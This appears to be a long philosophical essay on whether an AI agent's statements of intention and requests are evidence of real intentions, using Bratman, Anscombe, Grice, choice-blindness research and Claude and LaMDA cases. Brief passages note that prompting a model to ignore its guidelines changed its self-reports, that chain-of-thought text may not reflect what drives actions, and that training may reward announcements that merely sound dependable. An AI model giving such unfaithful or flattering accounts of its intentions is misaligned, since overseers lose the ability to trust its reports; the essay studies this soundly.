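# Whether an AI system's statements about its own intentions are evidence of intention

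## What a stated intention is, and what it would be evidence for

A programmer asks an AI agent, a language model that can run commands and edit files, to tidy up a software project. After reading through the folders, the agent writes, "I will delete the test files once the build passes." (The build turns source code into a working program, and it passes if it finishes without errors.) People state their intentions in sentences like this. If a colleague had written it, the programmer would take the matter as settled, copy anything worth keeping and turn to other work. Whether she has the same grounds for doing so when the agent writes it depends on what an intention is and on how the agent came to write the sentence.

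A stated intention is an utterance in which a speaker says what it intends, meant or wants done, such as "I meant to remove only the temporary ones" or "please do not run that script yet". Stated intentions are one kind of self-report, which is any statement a system makes about its own states. "I am not sure which compiler you use" is also a self-report, but it doesn't state an intention.

### Intention, desire, prediction and goal

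An intention is a state that settles what an agent will do, guides the action, and can be revised or given up for reasons. This definition draws on the work of the philosopher Michael Bratman, who objected to treating intention as a mixture of desire and belief. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), he asks why people plan ahead instead of deciding on the spot. One reason is that thinking takes time, which people may not have when they need to act. The other is that people have to coordinate their actions with their own later actions and with those of others. His example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he intends to take it, he has to work out how to reach the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he also plans to meet an old friend then. If he settles on a cab at six, he will normally at least try to take one at that time.

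An agent that intends to delete the test files after the build now has to find out which files count as test files. It cannot also plan to use those files tonight to check the release. When the build passes, it will normally try to delete them, and until then it will not reconsider the decision every time it lists a folder. Bratman counts this resistance to reconsideration as a defining feature of intention. The agent does have to reconsider if it comes to believe the deletion is impossible, but not if it finds a further reason to delete the files. Other cases fall in between. Someone who has chosen the theatre over a concert may find that the tickets cost more than expected. That is some reason to reconsider, but reconsidering takes time and effort, and it can be sensible to pay and go in.

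Intending to do something does not guarantee that one does it, as Bratman (1984) notes in *Two Faces of Intention* with the example of starting one's car. An intention may also have no visible sign before the action. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), someone intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. Likewise, while the build runs, the agent may intend to delete the files and show no sign of it except the sentence saying so.

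Desire does not settle anything in this way. Bratman can, without being irrational, want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today, knowing that he cannot do both. To intend both would be irrational. Making a desire stronger does not help, since even a person's strongest desire need not commit them to acting on it. And people intend things they do not want to do, such as exercise, as Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, points out. (Most philosophers would reply that there is a thin sense of "want" in which whoever intends also wants, and that what the reluctant jogger lacks is appetite.)

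Predictions are harder to separate from statements of intention. "The build will pass in ten minutes" is a prediction, and "I will delete the test files" has the same grammar. An agent could predict its own actions, for example from logs of past sessions, without having decided anything. In practice, intending to do something and predicting that one will do it tend to go together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Paul Grice's observation that it sounds odd to say one intends to do something but might not do it, and some philosophers have concluded that intending involves believing that one will act. Even on their view, a prediction that didn't guide action would not be an intention, and Elizabeth Anscombe held that predictions and intentions rest on different kinds of grounds.

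That leaves goals. An agent can have a goal and drop it a minute later. Cohen and Levesque, in *Intention is choice with commitment* (1990), add commitment to the goal, and they specify the commitment by the conditions under which the agent may let go. Creel, Menzel and Ioerger (2007), in *Intention Is Commitment with Expectation*, restate the definition. An agent x has a "persistent goal" that p when:

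(CHOOSE x (LATER p)) ∧ (BEL x ¬p) ∧ BEFORE[(BEL x p) ∨ (BEL x □¬p), ¬(CHOOSE x (LATER p))]

In words, x has chosen that p should come true later, believes that p is not true yet, and keeps this choice at least until x believes either that p is true or that it never will be. An agent intends an action when it has a persistent goal of having done the action immediately after believing it was about to do it. The requirement that the agent believe it was about to do the action excludes accidents. If the agent runs a clean-up script for some other purpose and the script happens to delete the test files, the agent has not carried out an intention to delete them.

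The definition has faults, several of which Munindar Singh identified in 1992. As Creel and colleagues explain, under the original assumptions a commitment to an improbable outcome can come true even though the agent does nothing about it. The assumptions also prevent an agent from intending the same type of action twice in a row, because a persistent goal requires the agent to believe that it has not just done that action. The repair is to tie each intended action to an outcome, so that a second deletion aims at something the first did not achieve, and to assume that agents do not put things off forever. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) describes an agent as "fanatically" committed if it keeps its commitment until it believes the goal is achieved or unachievable. A sensible agent would also drop the deletion on learning that the programmer still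 needs the files, so the definition has to allow agents to abandon intentions for reasons of that sort.

An agent can agree to a task with almost none of the commitment that intention involves. In *Intention as Commitment toward Time*, van Zee, Doder and colleagues (2020) imagine a household robot, Bobby, that agrees to buy beer for its owner. On the way, it turns back because the owner's partner wants the house cleaned, and then a friend arrives who wants the snow cleared off his car. Bobby never buys the beer. After a software update, it keeps its tasks but leaves each one to the last moment, and it reaches the grocery shop minutes after closing time. A third version follows a timetable it cannot rearrange, so it misses the shopping planned for two o'clock because it is cleaning from noon until three. All three versions could accept a task in the same words, but on Bratman's account the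 first has hardly formed an intention at all, while the other two have intentions but plan badly.

Some philosophers deny that intention is a state. Michael Thompson, whose view the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, treats intending to do something as already being on the way to doing it, however faintly. For the programmer, an intention still requires something besides the words on either view.

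### How a chat model comes to write the sentence

*The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how a language model produces text. Software splits the text so far, here the programmer's request and the folder listings, into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through many layers, each of which adjusts the numbers for one token based on others. The numbers the network computes along the way are its activations, and the model uses the last of them to derive a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back in. The model therefore produces "I will delete" one word at a time, and after "I will", "keep" may still be a likely continuation. This procedure neither requires nor rules out that the model has settled on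 deletion before it writes "delete".

Developers first train such a model to predict the next token across a large body of text, then train it further on sample conversations and on human rankings of its replies. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the agent only predicts tokens and therefore cannot intend anything. Millière and Buckner call inferences of this kind the "redescription fallacy", because they treat the objective a system was trained on as a complete description of what the system does. It would also be a mistake to infer an intention directly from fluent words.

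To a model, a conversation is one long text in which markers separate the user's turns from the assistant's turn, where the model's reply goes. Many recent models begin with a chain of thought, which is working text written before the answer or action. The agent's chain of thought might include the line "test files no longer needed, remove after build", but that line may not show the intention forming. Millière and Buckner cite findings that the content and logical validity of such text can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct, and that models can even do better after training on invalid or nonsensical working text. Those findings concern problem-solving. A plan in the chain of thought may still influence the deletion, since the model processes it along with the rest of the text, but one cannot assume that it does.

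Prefill is text that someone else writes and places in a model's turn as if the model had produced it. Where the interface allows it, a developer can type "I will delete the test files" at the start of the assistant's turn and let the model continue from there. The model processes the typed words as it would process its own, and the finished transcript may not show where the developer's words end and the model's begin. The model's computations make each word it generates probable before that word appears, but a person chose the prefilled words, and the model might have given them almost no probability.

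### Report, expression and commitment

If the model had settled on deletion while it was still reading the folders, the sentence may report that earlier state. The report would then be true or false in the same way as a remark about yesterday's plans.

An agent's statement of intention may express a present state rather than report an earlier one. A groan expresses pain without describing it, and someone who says "I'm off" while leaving is not consulting a memory. If the agent's statement works this way, the intention is present as the agent states it, and there is no earlier state for the statement to misreport.

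The sentence may instead create a commitment. People sometimes make up their minds by speaking, as when an undecided man says "right, I'll phone her tonight". Something similar could happen in a chat model, because its words stay in the text it processes to generate each later token. Once it has written "I will delete the test files", continuations that fit the announcement may become more likely.

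Prefill shows why the distinction matters. A sentence the developer typed does not express a state of the model, and it matches an earlier state only by luck or because the developer knew of that state. The sentence could still create a commitment. Suppose the agent afterwards works out which files count, turns down a job that would need them, deletes them when the build passes, and would have held off if it had learned that the programmer still needed them. By Bratman's standard it then has an intention, whoever wrote the words. A mere tendency to agree with the text would fall short of an intention, because it might not change in response to such news. Anyone who asks whether the sentence is evidence of an intention therefore has to say whether they mean one that existed before the words, arose with them or came after them.

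### How much the words weigh

An observation is evidence for a claim when it is more probable if the claim is true than if it is false. The likelihood ratio measures by how much:

P(report given intention) / P(report given no intention)

Multiplying the odds one gave the claim beforehand by this ratio gives the odds one should give it afterwards.

Suppose, for illustration, that the programmer starts with a probability of 0.5 that the agent intends to delete the files. Suppose also that an agent with the intention writes the sentence 90% of the time, and that an agent without it does so 80% of the time, because assistants habitually announce a next step. The ratio is 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and her probability rises to 0.45/(0.45 + 0.40), or about 0.53. If an agent without the intention wrote the sentence only 10% of the time, the ratio would be 9 and her probability would rise to 0.45/(0.45 +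 0.05), or 0.9. Her probability rises more in the second case only because an agent without the intention is less likely to write the sentence.

Fluent words that would appear with or without the intention are therefore weak evidence, however sincere they sound. Prefill, where the developer types the words, is the limiting case. If the developer would have typed the sentence whatever the state of the model, its probability is 1 with or without the intention, the ratio is 1, and the programmer should stay at 0.5 about any intention that came before the words. The absence of a sentence can be stronger evidence than its presence. With the rates at 0.9 and 0.8, the sentence is missing 0.1 of the time when the intention is there and 0.2 of the time when it is not, so its absence would lower her probability from 0.5 to about 0.33.

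Repeating the statement adds little evidence. Five independent statements, each with a ratio of 1.125, would raise her probability to about 0.64. But five statements in one session are far from independent, because the agent can see its earlier statements each time it makes a new one.

Real rates are hard to measure. A researcher can run the agent a thousand times and count how often the sentence appears, but to work out the ratio she must also know in which of those runs the intention was present. For that she needs confirmation, which is agreement between the stated intention and something other than the statement, such as later conduct, a measured internal state, or a correction that the agent makes when someone misunderstands it. The agent makes such corrections in response to challenge, which is a hearer's question, doubt or deliberate misreading that gives the speaker a chance to correct,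 defend or withdraw the statement. The importance of challenge is disputed. The constitutive claim is that nothing is an intention unless others could challenge and confirm it. The weaker, evidential claim is that others cannot know of an intention unless they can challenge and confirm it.

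## Why people are believed about their own intentions

If a colleague tells a programmer, "I will delete the test files once the build passes", she may ask him why, or ask him to wait, but she will not normally ask how he knows that he intends this. Hearers presume that a sincere speaker is right about his own present state of mind, and they do not expect him to have gathered evidence for it. Philosophers call this privilege first-person authority. The colleague does not have it when he predicts that the build will pass in ten minutes.

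### Expressing an intention and predicting one's own conduct

Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) distinguishes predictions from expressions of intention by the justification a speaker would give. One of her examples, "I am going to fail this exam", could be either. As Speaks (2004) explains in *A guide to Anscombe’s Intention, §§1-31*, a student who justifies it by saying that she has failed all the others has made a prediction. If she says that she wants to annoy her parents, she has expressed an intention. She might also offer as evidence that she always does what she wants, but this supports her claim only if she already intends to fail.

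Anscombe noticed that an expression of intention can be false in two ways. A colleague who says "I will delete the test files" is lying if he doesn't intend to delete them. If he intends to but then forgets, his statement was sincere but turns out to be false. He has authority about what he intends, but not about whether he will do it.

Anscombe's test for an intention is the question "Why?", when it asks for a person's reason rather than a cause. If someone asks why the lights went out, "we blew a fuse" gives a cause. If someone asks why a man walked out of a lecture, "he needed more coffee" gives his reason. Anscombe imagined a man working a pump handle to fill a house's water supply. Suppose he also throws an odd shadow on the rock behind him. He can give a reason for pumping, but if asked why he is making the shadow, he may reply that he didn't know he was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of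 Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe* explains that this answer shows he is not making the shadow intentionally. Someone who answers "No particular reason" accepts the question, and their action can still be intentional.

The programmer learns less by asking an AI agent the question. If the agent answers that earlier sessions in the log always ended this way, it has given evidence for a prediction. If it answers that the files would clutter the release, its answer has the form of a reason. But language models learn from text in which people give reasons when asked why, so a model could produce such an answer even if nothing had settled what it would do.

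The test is based on Anscombe's idea that people know what they are doing without observing themselves. She introduced it with the position of one's limbs, since a person can normally say that her knee is bent without looking at it. The more important case is intentional action, where a man crossing a room can say that he is opening the window without first watching where he goes. Anscombe compared him to someone who directs the construction of a building purely by giving orders, without seeing the site or receiving reports from it. If all goes well, the director knows what is being built because he ordered it. She called this practical knowledge.

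The philosopher Donald Davidson offered a counterexample. A man presses hard on his pen to make ten carbon copies at once. He may be intentionally making all ten while knowing only that he is trying to. Defenders of Anscombe reply that he does know he is making ten copies, since people can be in the middle of doing something without being sure that they will finish it. Paul Grice objected to the matching claim about the future, that a decision entitles someone to believe, without prior evidence, that he will act. Such an entitlement would be "licensed wishful thinking", a phrase quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Grice held that people infer what they will do from the state of their will and what they know of their abilities. On his view, the programmer can take the colleague's word about his will and check for herself whether he has permission to delete files.

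In Anscombe's best-known example, a man goes round town with a shopping list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopping list has butter on it and the man comes home with margarine, the mistake is in his performance, and it would be absurd to correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine" on the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man has bought margarine, the mistake is in the record. Thompson (1998), in *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret (1919–2001)*, writes that when a list and the basket don't match, the detective changes his list and the shopper changes what is in the basket.

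Suppose an AI agent announces that it will delete the test files but deletes the source files instead. If the announcement expressed an intention, the agent acted mistakenly and should restore the source files and delete the test files. If the announcement was only a forecast, the agent need only forecast more accurately next time. The agent's response to the mismatch is therefore some evidence of whether it announced an intention or a forecast, but not strong evidence, because an agent trained to fix whatever users complain about may restore the files in either case.

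Even so, a speaker's word about their own intentions is not final. Anscombe wrote *Intention* after opposing Oxford's decision to honour President Truman, whom she considered a murderer for bombing Hiroshima and Nagasaki. She thought it absurd that a bomber could make the deaths of civilians accidental by directing his thoughts elsewhere. *Anscombe on 'Practical Knowledge'* (2010) quotes her remark that anyone who wants to say something true about a man's intentions has a good chance of succeeding by mentioning what he actually did. Hearers defer to speakers in conditions where people's accounts of what they are doing mostly match what others can see.

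### Access, avowal and commitment

One traditional explanation of this authority is that people can observe their own intentions and nobody else can. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Knowledge* describes introspection, on this view, as inner observation that yields awareness of a mental state when it succeeds. People's authority then depends on the accuracy of their observation, which can fail. To have the same authority, a machine would need an intention and a process that detects it and shapes the machine's words accordingly. Its words would then depend causally on the intention, so if that state had been different, the machine would have said something different. Even so, researchers can record a network's activations, and with good enough methods they might detect the intention more reliably than the machine does.

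An avowal is a statement that ascribes a current state of mind to oneself, such as "I have a terrible headache". According to Dorit Bar-On's *Speaking My Mind*, a speaker making an avowal directly expresses the state it describes, rather than merely reporting it, and doesn't have to detect that state. This would explain why it seems out of place to ask for the speaker's evidence, as Minds Online's *Expression and Meaning* describes, and why hearers normally allow the speaker "the last word", a phrase of Bar-On's quoted in Byrne's *Review Essay of Dorit Bar-On's Speaking My Mind*. A cruder theory likens avowals to moans and giggles and denies that they are true or false. In Bar-On's version, avowals keep their ordinary meaning, so "I intend to go" is true if the speaker intends to go and false otherwise.

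A machine would avow an intention only if that intention produced the sentence, though it would not need a self-monitoring process. A groan from a loudspeaker does not express the loudspeaker's pain, and an announcement that AI assistants make out of habit would likewise express no intention, however natural it sounded.

Richard Moran starts from the fact that people often answer questions about their own minds by thinking about something else. Someone who wonders whether she believes a bridge is safe normally considers the bridge. When the programmer asks her colleague whether he means to delete the files, he may think about who uses them and whether the release needs them. In *Replies to Critics*, Moran (2007) distinguishes discovering what one already wants from working out what to want. In his example, he considers whether to tell a friend what a reader said about the friend's manuscript,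 and concludes that on balance he doesn't want to. That conclusion is itself his desire, so he needs no further step to form one. On this account, hearers defer to a speaker about his attitudes because it is up to him to decide what they are, and he is responsible for that decision. *Expressing First-Person Authority* defends deference on the similar ground that a person's statement represents an attitude that only she has the authority to constitute.

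People can lose this authority. Someone who is giving up smoking may find that her decision is not enough and turn to external aids to help her stick to it. She then has to wait and see whether they work, as she would if someone else were quitting. Moran says that in such a situation she cannot speak about her attitude with first-person authority.

A machine would have authority of this sort only if it reached its statement by weighing reasons for and against the action, if reaching the statement settled what it did, and if it withdrew the statement when the reasons no longer held. The programmer can find out whether writing "I will delete the test files" settles what the agent does only by seeing what it does next. Until someone has shown that it does, the agent is in much the same position as the smoker. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) also raises the prior question of whether a machine-learning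 system can commit itself to a content at all. The answer depends partly on what an assertion is. Some theories define assertion by its norms, such as a rule that one must assert only what one knows, while others treat it as an act of commitment.

Philosophers who side with Moran object that the observational view makes people spectators of their own minds. Brie Gertler answers this objection in *Self-Knowledge and Rational Agency* (2018), which defends the view that people's knowledge of their intentions rests on empirical justification. The dispute affects how a programmer would confirm an AI system's statement of intention. The programmer would look inside the network before the statement appears if the system detects its intentions, or at its later conduct if it makes up its mind by writing.

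### Reasons, swapped photographs and broken resolutions

Psychologists have found that people are often wrong about why they act. The classic evidence is in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson. In one of their studies, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was best. The pairs were identical, but shoppers chose the one on the far right over the one on the far left by almost four to one. When the researchers asked why, nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone rejected the suggestion that it had mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behaviour by applying general theories about what causes what, just as an onlooker would.

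Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller replied in 1978 that such experiments can hide the cause from the participants, who see only their own case while the researchers compare many. The conclusion also concerns only the causes of behaviour, and Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know more about their own plans than observers do. A shopper can correctly report that she intends to buy the right-hand pair and still be wrong about what drew her to it. According to the encyclopedia article *Self-Knowledge*, some philosophers have nevertheless treated self-reports in general as unreliable stories, while many others deny that fallibility justifies so much scepticism. The findings are a bigger problem for Anscombe's test. Speaks points out that someone who deceives herself about her reasons can still act intentionally, so a false answer to "Why?" does not show that she had no intention.

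In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found that people would even defend choices they had not made. Participants looked at pairs of photographs of women's faces and picked the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked why they had picked it. In three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph instead. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that 87% of the swaps went undetected at the time and 70% remained undetected after the experiment. Some participants explained their choice by citing features that only the rejected face had, and others cited features missing from the photograph they were holding.

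*Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* notes that the reasons people gave for swapped choices did not differ significantly from those they gave for real ones on measures such as certainty, specificity and emotionality. The likelihood ratio for a confident, detailed explanation would therefore be close to 1, and a listener could not use confidence or detail to tell whether the speaker had really made the choice.

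*Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur* argues that forgetting alone does not explain choice blindness. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* presents evidence from pupil measurements and behaviour that people detect some swaps without reporting them. The choice of a face also had few consequences. By contrast, someone who intends to catch a flight has booked a cab and turned down other plans, so they would soon notice if that intention were swapped for another.

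On the inner-access account, the participants simply misreported what they had chosen. The commitment account can be kinder to them. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe findings that people come to prefer the swapped option within seconds. The participants' statements were false about the past, but defending a face may have helped to create the preference they were describing. (Researchers have since tested whether language models, too, claim planted words as their own.)

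The link between intention and action is hard to measure because people often intend to do what they already do out of habit. Thomas Webb and Paschal Sheeran addressed this in a 2006 meta-analysis that pooled 47 experiments in which a treatment had changed people's intentions relative to a control group, and measured how much their behaviour had also changed. On average, intentions shifted by 0.66 standard deviations and behaviour by 0.36. *Factors Affecting Intention to Receive and Self-Reported Receipt of 2009 Pandemic (H1N1)*, a vaccination study from Hong Kong, cites a separate finding by Sheeran that about 47% of people who intend to act fail to do so.

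Later studies still find that intentions only partly predict behaviour. Yang, Li and Liu (2025), in *Inconsistency between words and deeds*, pooled 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour, which means that intentions account for about 17% of the variation in exercise (0.41 squared). For health behaviour more widely, *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one’s future self reduces the intention-behavior gap* puts the share at around 30%. Yang and colleagues also found that planning, including planning for obstacles, explains part of the link between intention and exercise. This fits Bratman's view that an intention leads to action by prompting further plans.

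These figures are a reason not to treat a stated intention as a forecast, but a much weaker reason to doubt that speakers know what they intend. A man who means to go running but stays on the sofa did intend to run, and in Anscombe's terms the mistake was in the performance. The figures would cast more doubt on speakers' knowledge of their intentions if many of those who failed to act had never formed an intention and had ticked the box because it seemed the sensible answer. A study that measures intention only by questionnaire cannot distinguish these people from those who intended to act and failed.

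### What hearers rely on, and what a machine inherits

People are thus more trustworthy about what they intend than about why, and a hearer can believe a friend's plan without believing his account of his motives. She can do this partly because they share what Ludwig Wittgenstein, Anscombe's teacher, called a form of life. Both learned to say "I'm going to" among people who make arrangements and complain when others break them. She knows from her own case what usually lies behind the words. (Philosophers disagree about whether mental words could have a meaning without such public criteria.)

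A language model learned the word "intend" from text that people wrote, so it can use the word as a person would and draw the right consequences from it. But the model's use of the word may not reflect an intention, as a person's normally does. Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, sets two conditions for treating a machine's statement about itself as evidence of what it reports: "I" must refer to the system producing the words, and the words must be connected to the state they report. She traced first-person talk through the training of two families of small models, Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia had no training in conversation, and only 62 of 42,500 continuations from one version of it contained an AI describing itself in the first person. She judged all 62 accidental. The phrase "as an AI language model" did not occur in Pythia's training text, but it occurred roughly 2,400 to 2,900 times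 per billion tokens in the sample dialogues that developers used to turn OLMo 2 into an assistant.

When Šekrst asked the finished OLMo 2 assistant plainly whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 replies. When the prompt told it to ignore its guidelines, it claimed to be conscious in 19 of 25. She also asked it to write a diary entry as itself, and 24 of 25 entries described a human day, with walks by a river or a jog through a park. Her models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, far fewer than current assistants, and her questions were about consciousness, which is harder to check than a statement about files. Still, people also write about their plans in diaries, so a model that can imitate their accounts of walks can imitate their statements of plans. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) argues that what language models say about themselves is generic. If so, "I will delete the test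 files" is mostly evidence of what any assistant would write at that point.

A programmer believes what her colleague says he intends partly because he has usually done what he said he would. This reason is easier to extend to an AI agent than some others. She cannot assume that the agent is as reliable as the people whose writing it learned from, but she can log what it announces and what it then does. The log becomes less useful whenever the developer replaces the underlying model. Even a perfect record can arise without any intention. For example, an agent might always announce that it will delete test files after a build, and always delete them, even if the announcement and the deletion are separate habits. She would learn more from sessions in which the agent announces something unusual, such as keeping the files, and then does it.

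The colleague also faces consequences for being wrong. The programmer will ask him what happened, and if it keeps happening she will stop relying on him. This makes people less ready to announce intentions they do not have, which is one reason to believe them when they announce one. An agent may apologise when she complains, but it loses nothing by apologising, and the next session may start with no record of the complaint. Developers could penalise broken announcements during training, provided that they compare the announcements with what the agent did. If the people rating its replies see only the text, training may instead reward announcements that merely sound dependable. Most of the harm from a false announcement falls on the programmer who has lost her files and on the company that sold her the agent.

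## What makes an utterance a request, and whether a language model can make one

When an AI agent writes "please do not run that script yet" to a programmer, the sentence is about her next action rather than the agent's, and what happens next is up to her. She may wonder whether the agent has asked her for something or only produced the words people use for asking. A request is an utterance or gesture meant to get someone to do something by letting them see that this is wanted. Many ways of getting people to do things are not requests in this sense.

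### What a speaker means

In *Meaning* (1957), Paul Grice imagines trying to get a very greedy man to leave his room. He could throw a pound note out of the window, and the man would go after it, or he could point to the door. Either might work, but Grice would mean something only by pointing. The man would go after the money even if he never guessed why Grice threw it, whereas pointing works by showing him that Grice wants him to leave.

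In its usual form, Grice's analysis has three clauses. A speaker means something by an utterance if the speaker intends:

- the hearer to respond in a certain way, for instance by leaving the room;
- the hearer to recognise that the speaker intends this;
- the hearer to respond at least partly because of that recognition.

Throwing the banknote satisfies only the first clause. The last clause excludes another of Grice's examples, in which Herod shows Salome the head of John the Baptist. Herod wants her to believe that John is dead, and he may be happy for her to see that he wants this, but the head would convince her whatever she thought of his intentions, so he has let her know without telling her. A communicative intention is an intention to affect a hearer by getting the hearer to recognise that very intention.

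In 1964, P. F. Strawson showed that all three clauses can hold without a request being made. In a domestic version of his case, a man wants his flatmate to fix a tap. He loosens it to make it drip, knowing that she is watching from the hall and that she thinks he hasn't noticed her. He expects her to work out that he wants her to fix it, and to fix it for that reason. This meets all three clauses, but he has not asked her to fix the tap, because he is hiding the fact that he wants her to work this out. Strawson therefore required the speaker also to intend the hearer to recognise that she is meant to work out what he wants. That is a lot to have in mind when asking for the salt, and it seems too much for a one-year-old who points at a cup.

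### Attempts and uptake

Grice's analysis covers telling and warning as well as asking. John Searle's *Speech Acts* (1969) sets out what a request requires. For an utterance to be a request that the programmer leave the script alone, she must be able to leave it alone, and it must not be obvious to both her and the speaker that she would do so anyway. The speaker must want her to leave it alone, and the utterance must count as an attempt to get her to do so.

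Searle calls this last condition essential because it makes the utterance a request. A host who asks a guest to stay for another drink while hoping he will go home has still made a request, though an insincere one. A machine that wanted nothing might therefore still make requests, all of them insincere, provided its utterances counted as attempts. Convention helps them count, since English speakers use "please" and the imperative to make requests. But a teacher who writes "please shut the door" on the board as an example of the imperative is not asking anyone to shut a door. For Searle, the speaker must also intend the hearer to recognise the attempt through the meaning of the words.

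The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished three things that speakers do with words. Frankish (2024), in *What are large language models doing?*, illustrates them with "You should go". Saying the words is a locutionary act, advising someone to go is an illocutionary act, and convincing the person to go is a perlocutionary act. Requesting is also an illocutionary act, so if the programmer reads the agent's message and runs the script anyway, the agent may still have made a request that she refused.

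Austin held that a speaker performs an illocutionary act, such as a request, only if the hearer understands the message and recognises what kind of act it is. He called this uptake. Strawson thought it was normally enough to aim at uptake. A swimmer who shouts for help towards an empty beach has asked for help on Strawson's view, but has only tried to on Austin's. Neither philosopher thought that uptake was sufficient. If a man mutters to himself that he could do with a coffee, a colleague may think he is asking for one and bring it to him, but he has not made a request.

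Strawson also distinguished requests from acts that depend on the rules of an institution. In bridge, saying "two hearts" in turn is a bid because the rules make it one, so a computer program can make a bid just as a person can. Some requests also depend on such rules. If a completed form counts as a request for folder access under a company's rules, an AI agent that files the form has made the request, whatever is going on inside it. No such rules apply to "please do not run that script yet".

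### What two Claude models asked for

In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to keep the weights (the numbers fixed by training) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It also promised that before retiring a model it would interview it about its development and use and record any preferences it expressed about future models, but it did not promise to act on them. In a trial of the process, Claude Sonnet 3.6's answers were mostly neutral about its own retirement, but they included requests that Anthropic standardise the interviews and give more support to users attached to models facing retirement. Anthropic then wrote a standard protocol for the interviews and published a pilot support page.

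Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on 5 January 2026, was the first model to go through the full process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that interviewers told the model about its deployment and how users had responded to it, then asked about its preferences. It expressed an interest in continuing to explore topics it was passionate about and in sharing its "musings, insights, or creative works" outside its replies to users. Anthropic suggested a blog, the model agreed, and the company set up a newsletter to publish its weekly essays for at least three months. Staff review each essay and post it by hand without editing it, and Anthropic says it has a high bar for vetoing one. The company also kept the model available to paying subscribers and to developers who apply, but it says it did so mainly because of the model's unusual character and popularity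 with users.

PCWorld's *Anthropic's first 'retired' AI has a blog* (2026) reported that the model had requested a blog. According to Anthropic, the company suggested the blog, so the model accepted an offer rather than making a request. If the model requested anything, it was a more general opportunity to write something other than replies.

Two of Searle's conditions are easy to check for that wider request. Anthropic could grant it, and before the interview nobody would have thought it obvious that a retired model would go on publishing. (Sonnet 3.6's request for standard interviews is less clear on this point, since a company that runs a pilot often standardises the process afterwards.)

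It is harder to say whether the utterance counted as an attempt. The model expressed an interest when answering a question, and people often ask for things that way. If a departing employee says in her exit interview that she would love to keep writing for the company magazine, her manager will probably take her to be asking. Searle later used his own conditions for requests to explain such indirect requests. A request requires the speaker to want something, so saying that one wants it is a standard way to ask. Anthropic's post calls the model's answer a "request for an ongoing channel", so the answer had uptake. But the manager is right only if the employee meant him to take her remark as a request, and Anthropic's reading likewise depends on what the model meant.

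The interview also doesn't establish that the model wanted to write. Chat models nearly always state preferences when asked, so the fact that this one did is very weak evidence that it had any. The content of the preference might be more informative, but Anthropic describes Opus 3 as prone to philosophical monologues, and a model with that style would probably express interest in producing more of them whether or not it wanted anything. The company acknowledges that the specific context can bias a model's answers, as can the model's trust in Anthropic and its confidence that the interview is legitimate. The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* repeats the caveat about context. The preference would be better evidence if the model expressed it in many interviews with differently worded questions, including some that suggested other ways to spend retirement.

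An earlier case ended differently. In June 2022, the Google engineer Blake Lemoine published conversations with LaMDA, the company's chat model. He reported that it wanted Google to seek its consent before experimenting on it and to treat it as an employee rather than property. Google rejected his claim that LaMDA was sentient and dismissed him the following month. Lemoine took LaMDA to be making requests, but Google did not. Anthropic took Opus 3 to be making a request and acted on it. The outcomes differed at least partly because the hearers did, so their reactions cannot settle whether either model was asking for anything.

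### Whether the words mean what they seem to mean

Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, set out three claims that cannot all be true: what chatbots write is meaningful, it can be meaningful only if chatbots have communicative intentions, and they do not have such intentions. Philosophers have rejected each of the three.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that nothing chatbots write is meaningful. In one example, Sita sees something stuck in a window, takes it to be a flying mammal, and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false, although it would be true if "bat" meant what her hearers naturally take it to mean. They infer that her intention determines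 which meaning the word has. They argue that the same holds for all words, since any string of sounds or letters could belong to many possible languages. If they are right, a model without intentions could not even produce a sentence that means "please do not run that script yet".

Hattiangadi and Schoubye say the intention behind an utterance can be implicit, in reply to the objection that people rarely think about conventions or meanings when they talk. Sita means the animal simply because a thought about the animal led her to say "bat". They give several reasons for thinking that nothing comparable happens in a language model. The software that splits text into tokens assigns "bat" the same number whichever meaning it has. Training teaches the model to predict tokens, so if it intends anything, it intends to predict the next one. And because the software picks each token partly at random,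 the same question can produce contradictory answers.

The point about tokens applies only to the first step of processing, before the network's layers take the surrounding words into account. Stone and Stojnić describe how training separates uses of "racket" near tennis vocabulary from its other uses. A model's activations at "bat" can therefore differ between a conversation about cricket and one about caves. The point about training is an example of what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy. Randomness is a more serious problem, because if a model's answer changes from one run to the next, no settled thought can explain the answer.

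Researchers can measure how often this happens. Frankish asked an early version of ChatGPT where the novelist Balzac was married. It answered Berdychiv, in Ukraine, and gave the same answer when he asked where the bride had been that day and where a Balzac fan should go to see the town. In another trial it answered Paris. On Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account of implicit intention, then, the question is whether an internal state with the right content explains what the model writes. Their general description of how models work does not answer that question.

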